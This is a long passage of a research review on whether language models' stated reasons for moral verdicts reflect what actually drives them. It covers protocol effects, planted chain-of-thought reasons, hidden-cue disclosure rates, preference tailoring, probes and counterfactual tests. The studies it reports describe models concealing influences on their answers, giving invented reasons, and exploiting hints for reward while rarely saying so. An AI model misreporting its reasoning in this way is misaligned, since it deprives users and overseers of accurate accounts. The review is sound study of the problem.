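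Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that two further experiments, with 249 and 503 people, had the same result. In the last experiment, a third group paused to think about their intuitions instead of reasons, and their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way. The effect therefore seems to come from looking for reasons and not simply from pausing. Sensitivity to consequences changed in only one of the three experiments.

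The timing of reasons seems to matter. Ng and colleagues describe earlier studies by Stanley and others in which people made a decision and then evaluated reasons for or against it. People rarely changed their minds, even when the reasons opposed their choice.

People's judgments also shift without reasons. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), participants rated the same scenarios on three occasions. Those who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 16 to 19 per cent of the changes in ratings. Human verdicts, too, contain some baseline noise, which is easy to mistake for the effect of reflection in a before-and-after comparison.

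### Building a judgment or taking on a role

Asking a model for reasons might change its verdict because the reasons help produce it. A model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a consideration it mentions early can decide a close case. The gains that Chakraborty and colleagues found fit this explanation, as does Madur's finding that changes in verdict were concentrated in disputed scenarios. The immediate verdict would then be a snap judgment and the one that follows the reasons a considered judgment. Both would be the model's own, as they are when a person reconsiders.

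If the form of the question changes a model's verdict, an explanation obtained in one way cannot account for a verdict obtained in another. For example, a model might condemn a nurse when it has to answer at once, but when it has to explain first, it might write about the danger to her patient and then excuse her. Even if that explanation accounts well for why the model excused her, it doesn't show why the model condemned her when it answered at once. Haidt had a similar worry about Kohlberg's interviews.

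The other explanation is that the format changes the role the model takes on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that a model acts as a moral judge when it is given a set of labels and told to choose one, but as a supportive adviser when it is given only the post. This fits the effect of moving the instructions, since the move gave the models nothing new to reason about.

Explicit roles have large effects. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variations on the trolley problem and told them to answer as ethics experts, usually guided by a particular moral outlook. The models pulled the lever 31 per cent of the time when that outlook was family loyalty and 82 per cent when it was utilitarianism. Turning on reasoning raised the rate by only 7 percentage points in Qwen and Gemini. But an instruction to be utilitarian gives the model a moral premise as well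 as a role, so these figures don't show that a change of format works in the same way. Ding and colleagues also asked for an explanation in every condition, so they can't isolate the effect of asking for one.

If the form of the question leads a model to answer as either a judge or an adviser, a sympathetic reply is weak evidence that the model finds the narrator innocent. A tactful friend may think someone behaved badly and still talk only about how to put things right. It would also be a mistake to treat the judge's verdict as the model's real opinion and the adviser's reply as politeness. People who bring a quarrel to a chatbot usually describe it in their own words, without listing possible verdicts, so the replies they get may be closer to the adviser's.

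Both readings could be partly right, and these experiments cannot separate them, because asking for an explanation first adds reasons and also changes the task. A useful control would have the model summarise the story before giving its verdict. The model would still write a paragraph first, but one without an argument. If summaries changed as many verdicts as explanations did, the reasons in the explanations would be unlikely to be the cause.

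Whichever reading is correct, a verdict from one protocol is the model's answer to a question in a particular form. A verdict that stays the same when the form changes is better evidence of the model's view, but many verdicts change. Across all four protocols in the Reddit experiment, verdicts that blamed no one changed at least once in 82.8 per cent of cases, and even those that blamed the other party changed in 40.5 per cent. Researchers who use matched cases to test an explanation therefore need to keep the protocol fixed, or they may attribute a change of verdict to the patient's age when a change in protocol caused it.

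## Reasons written before the verdict and reasons written after it

The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed more than a fifth of their verdicts on Reddit quarrels when they had to explain themselves first. An explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, and the verdict may influence an explanation written afterwards.

The order of reasons and verdict does not show whether an explanation is faithful. A post hoc explanation can accurately describe how the model reached its verdict, and a model that writes its reasons first may already have settled on one. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer early but continue to write out reasoning.

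Models can also do work that never appears in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler text made many models more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the text did not show whatever extra work produced the right answers.

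### Trolley problems in both orders

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders using 640 short trolley problems. In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups of one to five people. The groups differ in size, age, gender, social status or fitness, so a model might choose between a boy and an elderly man, or between one doctor and five criminals. Dozens of models gave more than 400,000 answers. In one condition they reasoned step by step before choosing whom to save, and in the other they chose first and then gave their reasons.

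Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight for each of two ethical theories. Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes, so the consequentialist types included saving the most lives, saving whoever would live longest and saving whoever would contribute most to society. Deontology judges an action by duties, rights and rules, so the deontological types included treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. Two graduate students checked the sorting and mostly agreed with it, but one rated only 64 answers and the other only eight.

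The main measure is the gap between the two kinds of reason:

gap = (share of reasons that are consequentialist) − (share that are deontological)

The gap between the consequentialist and deontological shares runs from −1, when every reason is deontological, to +1, when every reason is consequentialist. The sorting model listed the reasons from most to least relevant, and the first has a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. An answer with a consequentialist reason first and a deontological one second therefore has shares of ⅔ and ⅓, and a gap of ⅓.

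Samway and colleagues also measured how often models saved the larger group. If a model saves five people instead of one, it saves four extra lives. Its score is the number of extra lives it saved divided by the number it could have saved. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, one that always saves the smaller group scores 0, and one that picks at random scores about 0.5.

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
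|---|---|---|
| Gap, all problems | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Gap, problems about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gap, problems about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, problems about social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gap, problems about fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Share of extra lives saved | 0.792 | 0.641 |

In all four kinds of problem, the reasons that models gave before deciding were less consequentialist than those they gave afterwards. But the averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models' chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles. The average gap of 0.052 is slightly on the consequentialist side, equivalent to about 53 per cent consequentialist reasons and 47 per cent deontological ones. Only the problems about gender and social status leaned deontological on average.

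The sign of the overall average also depends on the mix of problems. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, because the number of lives could then be a reason for choosing one group. Including more choices between one person and five would have raised the average.

Longer reasoning before a decision does not always make models more deontological, either. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason at length with similar ordinary models told to reason before deciding. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts. For example, the gap was 0.18 for QwQ 32B and −0.09 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

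#### Different verdicts need different reasons

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies on patterns from its training, such as associations with particular social groups, and then constructs a consequentialist justification. That may be right, but the models also reached different verdicts in the two conditions, saving a smaller share of the extra lives when they decided first. The two sets of reasons therefore explain different decisions.

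Suppose a model gives its verdict first and chooses to save a doctor rather than five criminals. The obvious defence is that the doctor will save other people's lives, which is a consequentialist reason. When it reasons first, the same model might save the criminals because all lives have equal value, which counts as a deontological reason. The reasons would differ only because the verdicts did, and both explanations could be faithful. To separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict, a researcher could compare only problems on which the model reached the same verdict in both orders.

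The prompt labeled the reasoning section "Scratchpad" when it came first and "Reasoning" when it came second, because models told to decide first still tended to put anything called a scratchpad at the beginning. The two labels may draw out different kinds of writing, which further complicates the comparison.

#### Reasons and choices across models

Samway and colleagues suggest that chains of thought reveal more about a model's moral decisions than later explanations do. For each type of reason, they calculated the correlation between how often a model used it and how many extra lives that model saved. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons given before the decision. This is their best evidence, though they acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

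These correlations compare one model with another. They show that models that often mention the number of lives also tend to save more people, but not that a given model saves the larger group when it mentions numbers. A strong correlation could also arise if models chose early and then wrote reasons leading up to that choice.

The theory behind a reason was a poor guide to the choice. Models that often appealed to equality, a deontological reason, tended to save more lives, and the overall gap did not correlate strongly with lives saved. "Every life counts equally" can be used to argue for flipping a coin or for saving the five.

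### Replacing the reasons

A more direct way to test whether earlier reasons influence a verdict is to change the reasons and keep the question the same. *MoReBench* (2025), which presents a collection of moral dilemmas for testing models' reasoning, reports such a test on 30 cases. Human experts wrote reasoning in favour of each of the two possible actions, and their text replaced the model's own thinking before it chose an action. The paper concludes that the content of the reasoning can materially influence the choice, and that chains of thought are "moderately faithful" in this setting.

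This shows that a moral verdict can depend on the text before it. But an expert's argument for the opposite action may be more persuasive than anything the model would have written itself. A model could change its verdict after reading such an argument even if the reasons it writes itself make no difference to its choice.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues used a single experiment to test both the reasons models write before an answer and those they write after it. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose questions for which one item almost always appeared. Without interference, each model included that item in more than 99 per cent of its lists.

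The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's chain of thought telling it to leave out Einstein. The reason given was either extreme (he was human and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). When Einstein was missing from the list, they asked the model why.

| Model | Expected item still listed: extreme / plausible | Planted reason admitted: extreme / plausible |
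|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The planted text had a large effect on the answers, but the later explanations usually didn't mention it. Models instead wrote, for instance, that they had wanted a diversity of fields or had preferred scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. These reasons are more defensible than hatred of humans, but they explain Einstein's omission less accurately.

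However, the planted sentence was an instruction as well as a reason, and models may follow instructions in their chain of thought more readily than they act on ordinary considerations. The test for an admission was also strict, since the model had to restate the planted reason and present it as its own. The questions weren't moral ones, but a model giving a moral verdict can likewise be strongly influenced by a reason it wrote, or appears to have written, and then give a different reason when asked.

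### Hidden cues

Most studies of whether chains of thought are faithful add something to the question rather than to the reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added features that pushed models towards particular answers, such as a pattern in where the correct option appeared in the example questions. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the added features.

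Researchers usually ask a question without a cue, then ask it again with a cue pointing to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the cue. The disclosure rate is the share of switches in which the chain of thought does so.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, and they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

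Young repeated the main test on 12 open models with 498 questions, mostly about science and other academic subjects. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key, 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model itself had chosen that answer before.

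These rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young's main judge, a Claude model, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, counted many passing mentions as disclosure. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

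A rough keyword search also found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But a final answer to a multiple-choice question may contain little explanation of any kind, so omitting the hint there is weaker evidence of suppression than omitting it from a long chain of thought.

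#### Cues about what the user believes

The newest of these experiments used cues closer to moral opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed something about the user, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, or held utilitarian or deontological ethics. The model might then be asked for advice on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees.

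Some cues stated the user's preference directly, while others were e-mails, notes or browsing records from which the model had to infer it. The cues came either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model appeared to have used, such as a search of the user's files. By Gema and colleagues' standard, the chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the cue.

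All 15 models met this standard more often when the cue stated the preference than when they had to infer it, and more often when the cue came from the user than from a tool. The difference between user and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When raw records came from a tool, about a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers took the user's side without any recorded decision to do so. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

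Some of those answers would have taken the same side without the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases in which the model had taken a firm position without it, but they couldn't show that the cue caused any particular answer. The published rates combine all five kinds of preference, so they don't show whether models were more open about adapting to a user's ethics or to their politics.

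The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had been tailored. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the chain of thought improved its score by at most 0.019 over what it achieved with the conversation and the answer alone.

#### What the cue tests imply for moral verdicts

A planted cue has a known effect, which makes it useful for testing whether models leave out influences on their answers. In the nurse example, however, the model left out the patient's age, which is part of the story and may be morally relevant. A model that reports a professor's opinion might still fail to mention age. Disclosure also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

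The tests also can't confirm that the reasons a model gives affected its verdict, only that it left out something that did. A model could admit that it followed the professor, add three moral considerations that made no difference, and still pass.

Moral questions may also leave more room for unfaithful reasoning than difficult factual ones. A model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right. Gema and colleagues point out that adapting an answer to a user's preference may not require several steps, so the model's chain of thought can serve as an optional report. Many moral verdicts don't require several steps either, since a model can answer "permissible" immediately.

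Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on moral as well as factual questions, telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, strong pressure corrected 40.2 per cent of wrong answers and overturned 31.8 per cent of right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them more likely to yield to this irrelevant pressure, whether it pushed them towards the right answer or the wrong one.

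Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models had answered only 50.3 per cent of the two-choice moral questions correctly, about the same as guessing. If their first answers had no connection with the official ones, pressure towards the official answer should change their answers as often as pressure away from it. The experiment is better evidence that a stranger's opinion can change a model's moral verdict than that models can't recognise moral truth.

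Hao and colleagues excluded closed models because their full chains of thought are not public. Young also tested only open models, as did Gema and colleagues. The disclosure rates may therefore not hold for the leading closed models.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral reasons in a model's internal activity. Each layer of the model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict something from one layer's numbers, such as whether a passage is about fairness. If the probe succeeds on new passages, that layer contains the information.

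Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked models to reason about moral cases in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, according to how much the text drew on each. In GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the theory with the most points changed from one step to the next more than half the time, and only about one answer in six kept the same one throughout. Some of these changes are probably minor. The leading theory often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in the scores could put another theory ahead.

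Huang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the scores from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. The best probes had an error 17 to 22 per cent lower than predictions that ignored this activity. But the probes read the activity at the end of each written step, and the scores described that same step. After a model writes a sentence about consequences, its activity will contain some record of that sentence. The probes may have detected this record, which needn't affect the verdict.

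To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. Huang and colleagues added numbers to the models' internal activity to steer how they combined ethical theories. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4 percentage points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may account for some of the change. Probes worked best at different layers from those where a separate analysis estimated steering would have the most effect.

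Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had more consistent results in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 14 models, they found a separate pattern of activity for each of these five concerns. The patterns were already present in base models, and post-training altered them. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern, the model's score for that concern on a moral questionnaire rose or fell almost in proportion.

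This evidence is causal, but it concerns questionnaire answers. Someone can rate loyalty as very important and still decide that an employee should report a dishonest colleague. Yu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the loyalty pattern affects a model's verdict on such a case, or that a model whose explanation mentions loyalty used that pattern to reach its verdict.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* shows most clearly that a model can represent a concept without relying on it much. The researchers tested moral pairs of phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, as well as pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models favoured the category human annotators chose 81 to 92 per cent of the time.

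The researchers then removed the pattern of activity that carried this category from the eight smallest models. In seven of them, this reduced the preference for the better phrase in the moral pairs by only 2 to 11 per cent. Removing ten of the components that pass information between tokens reduced the preference by a fifth to a quarter, in both moral and non-moral pairs. The models could distinguish immoral conduct from rude conduct, but they judged both largely with the same components. If one of them explained that an act was "morally wrong, not just impolite", it would probably have the category right, but the category would have contributed little to its verdict.

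In the same study, many internal features that had seemed to respond to moral content turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, which shows how easily a probe or similar method can mislead. Reblitz-Richardson also distinguishes between what researchers can decode from a model and what the model uses. In preliminary checks on one small model, removing the pattern for one moral concern harmed the model's text about that concern more than its text about others, but the checks lacked the controls needed to rule out other explanations.

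In the nurse example, a probe could probably read the patient's age from the internal activity of any model that understood the story, even one that would condemn the nurse whatever the patient's age. To show that the breach of confidence caused the verdict, a researcher would have to remove the model's representation of the breach without changing its understanding of anything else, and see whether the verdict changed. The experiments described here manipulated much broader categories, such as care or morality as a whole. A far easier test is to give the nurse permission in the story and ask the model again.

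## Testing a model's explanations on matched moral cases

Giving the nurse permission and asking the model again changes one factor in one story. For a full test of the model's explanations, a researcher picks the factors that might matter and writes a version of the story for each combination of them. The model judges every version many times, in separate conversations and under the same elicitation protocol, and gives a reason each time. The researcher estimates from the verdicts how much each factor changes the model's answer, then checks whether the explanations name the factors that changed it. Cushman and colleagues used similar logic with Evan, Frank and Dennis.

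### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The nurse's patient is 34 or 15, and either has or has not given the nurse permission to tell the patient's mother about the depression, which makes four stories. A model judges each story 100 times. The table shows how often it condemns the nurse.

| | No permission | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 34 | 90 | 10 |
| Patient aged 15 | 30 | 6 |

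The lack of permission adds 80 condemnations (90 − 10) when the patient is 34, but only 24 (30 − 6) when the patient is 15. The average effect of lacking permission is therefore (80 + 24) / 2 = 52 percentage points. The average effect of age is (60 + 4) / 2 = 32 points, but nearly all of this comes from the stories without permission. The effect of lacking permission is 56 points larger when the patient is an adult, an interaction that no single pair of stories could have revealed.

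Suppose that 95 per cent of the model's 400 explanations mention confidentiality or consent, and 4 per cent mention the patient's age. The explanations cite a factor that does affect the model's verdicts, but they nearly always omit age, which can change those verdicts by 60 points.

Repeating each question guards against chance. If the researcher had asked about each patient only once, the two verdicts in the case without permission would have matched 34 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), hiding the effect of age. In the case with permission, the verdicts would have differed about 15 per cent of the time, which could look like an effect of age, even though the gap between 10 and 6 condemnations in 100 is small enough to be chance.

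Running the same stories more times can't make up for a poor choice of factors. If the explanations also mention the stigma of depression, these results can't show whether it affected the judgments, because the patient has depression in all four stories. Varying the illness as well would double the number of stories to eight, and ten factors with two options each would require 1,024. Also, 400 runs about one nurse don't show how the model would judge a doctor or a priest, so the researcher needs many different stories as well as many runs of each.

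### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job: a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

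To measure a factor's effect, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the proportions of each answer before and after a change. It is zero when the proportions are identical. Swapping the genders raised the older candidate's share from 26 to 70 per cent and cut the younger one's from 74 to 30 per cent, so the effect was

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

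They also estimate how often the explanations imply that each factor influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these rates and the factors' effects. A score of 1 means the rates rise exactly in line with the effects, and a negative score means factors with smaller effects tend to have higher rates.

The researchers applied the method to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and each tested model answered every version 50 times. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, they analysed all the questions together, assuming that similar factors have effects of similar size.

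In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must choose which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined". GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, though his action was just as ambiguous as before. The explanations never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.64 on the answers, but always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03.

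Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to avoid such judgments when a question mentions a social group. Refusing to call either man incompetent is surely right, and ambiguity is a good reason to refuse. But the explanation is still unfaithful, because ambiguity alone did not stop GPT-4o from choosing someone.

On the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty is too large to rank them confidently, and all three models are now old. The score can also be perfect when explanations almost never mention a factor that affected the judgment. In the invented example, permission had a larger effect than age and appeared in more explanations. With only two factors, that is enough for a correlation of 1, even though the explanations almost never mentioned age. Each factor's effect and how often explanations mention it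 are therefore more informative than the score. Matton and colleagues also argue that knowing how explanations mislead is at least as important as a number.

### Using explanations to predict verdicts

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, rather than estimating the effect of each factor. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven collections. Six collections concern practical predictions, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave a job, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

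Each model answered and explained the first case in a pair, and separately answered the second. Sometimes it had to explain before answering and sometimes afterwards, so the results combine reasoning given in advance with post hoc explanations. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to the second case, once knowing only the first case and its answer, and once with the explanation as well.

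The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The top line is the improvement, and the bottom line is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

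The explanations therefore closed about 35 per cent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy and perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, the figure ranged from 11 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but this pattern did not hold across all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4 per cent, below the much smaller Gemma model. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the chains of thought did, perhaps because the chains were over five times as long.

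These scores depend partly on which model is predicting. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model would change its answer. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the pairs in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4 per cent. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the first answer sound firm, whether or not it named the real cause. Gemini 3 Flash made this error less often without explanations, and explanations closed about 23 per cent of its gap, compared with 34 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

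#### Explanations from other models

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired, poorly paid saleswoman would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how new she was, while Claude stressed that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers to the second case when they read each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

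On average, though, the difference was small. Models' own explanations were better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But in the GPT-5 family, where the advantage was largest, other models' explanations scored 31.7 per cent, nearly nine-tenths of the 35.9 per cent for the models' own. This recalls Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves, and it makes a high NSG weak evidence that a model has reported on its own workings.

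#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was about 15 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The label is a little too harsh, since the predictors might all have been wrong without the explanation too. If the model's second answer was a fluke, even an accurate explanation would not have helped them predict it.

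Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one such explanation. The model predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her job as the main reason. When she was instead Black and divorced, the model predicted that she did not. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed, this pair can't show which one mattered or whether both were needed to change the prediction.

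Mayne and colleagues deliberately let two features differ in these collections because, they argue, changing one factor at a time misses interactions and can create impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to their own data, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. It also produced a car dilemma in which hitting a barrier killed the pedestrians, because the passengers and pedestrians had traded places but the crash still killed the same people. Anyone who writes matched moral cases faces the same problem. Making the nurse's patient 15 may also change what the nurse can legally tell the patient's mother, and that difference may affect the model's answer even if the story never mentions it.

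### The moral dilemmas alone

The overall NSG figures average results from the moral dilemmas with results from collections on other subjects, such as diabetes and bank marketing. For the dilemmas alone, the average NSG across models was only 6.0 per cent, the lowest of the seven collections. The highest was 42.8 per cent, for diabetes. On the dilemmas, a model's own explanation also had an advantage of only 0.9 percentage points over another model's.

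Some models' explanations made their verdicts harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 per cent, which means the predictors made about 130 errors with its explanations for every 100 they made without them. The other Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models also had scores clearly below zero.

The low average does not necessarily mean that the explanations are false. Mayne and colleagues generated the dilemmas by computer and paired those that involved the same kinds of people in different numbers or arrangements. Some dilemmas set equal numbers of people against each other, and a model may have no stable preference between them. In one such case, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, the explanation was faithful but did not help predict the next answer. Checking it would have required asking the same question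 again, but the method uses only one answer to each case.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much inconsistent answers lowered two models' scores, but only for all seven collections combined. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the poor result on moral dilemmas comes from arbitrary choices and how much from misleading explanations.

They also describe the result as consistent with Matton and colleagues' work, which they take to show that models are less faithful on ethical issues. In Matton and colleagues' own results, however, all three models scored higher on the stereotype questions than on the medical ones. But when Mayne and colleagues applied NSG to stereotype questions from the same collection, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4 per cent and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 per cent, far below their overall results of about 35 per cent. The two methods can give different impressions of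 similar material. NSG rewards only explanations that help with prediction, whereas Matton and colleagues' score rewards mentioning the more influential factors more often.

#### One reversal in detail

The dilemma about four men and four women, in which GPT-5.2 chose to kill the men both times, comes from this collection. In the first version, the men were inside the car and would die if it went straight into a barrier. The women were crossing on a red signal and would die if it swerved. Each group had two doctors, an executive and one person with no stated job.

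GPT-5.2 defended going straight by objecting to deliberately redirecting the car into people outside its path, and added that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. When the men and women traded places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although both reasons still applied because the choice was still between killing passengers by going straight and killing pedestrians by swerving.

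If the model gave these answers consistently, gender would be an operative principle, and its stated reasons would not fully explain its verdicts. But the model answered each version only once, and a model that ignored gender and tossed a coin would kill the men both times in a quarter of such pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers, which two coin-tossing models would both do in only one of 16 such pairs. This agreement is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because 18 models and 1,000 pairs of dilemmas gave the researchers about 18,000 chances to find a striking reversal, and they selected this one as an illustration.

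Running each version a hundred times would settle whether gender mattered in this dilemma. The researcher would still need to test other dilemmas to learn whether the model generally favours women or does so only when a dilemma includes a barrier, a red signal and two doctors.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also propose the altered case itself. The researcher asks the model what would have to be different for it to excuse the nurse, then gives it that version in a new conversation. An advantage of this kind of answer, called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, is that anyone can check it.

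In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions in three tasks, then propose a change to the input that would reverse each prediction. In one task, for example, the models judged whether someone of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers had already asked each model about every combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse its answer.

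When the researchers asked for a change, the proposals nearly always worked but were often excessively large. Asked to alter a house to make it worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. That would raise almost any estimate, so it reveals little about how o3 judged a house's value. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of proposals that reversed the answer fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

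Random variation does not seem to explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of its failed proposals failed under every wording. A model asked about the nurse could fail in the same two ways. It might say that it would excuse her if the patient were a child in mortal danger who had begged her to tell, which is probably true but almost useless. Or it might say that it would excuse her if the patient were 33, but still condemn her when given that case.

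*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten open models could edit film reviews, or short texts in a test of logical inference, to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The 2025 study found no clear relationship between this skill and general ability, but its smallest model had 27 billion parameters, compared with one billion in the 2026 study, so size may matter most among small models.

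Kalyvas and colleagues also told models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and better matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's answer less reliably. Asking for reasons made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. Neither study used moral cases, which often have no numerical boundary to find, so the studies' success rates may not carry over to them.

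#### Predicting the effect of a particular edit

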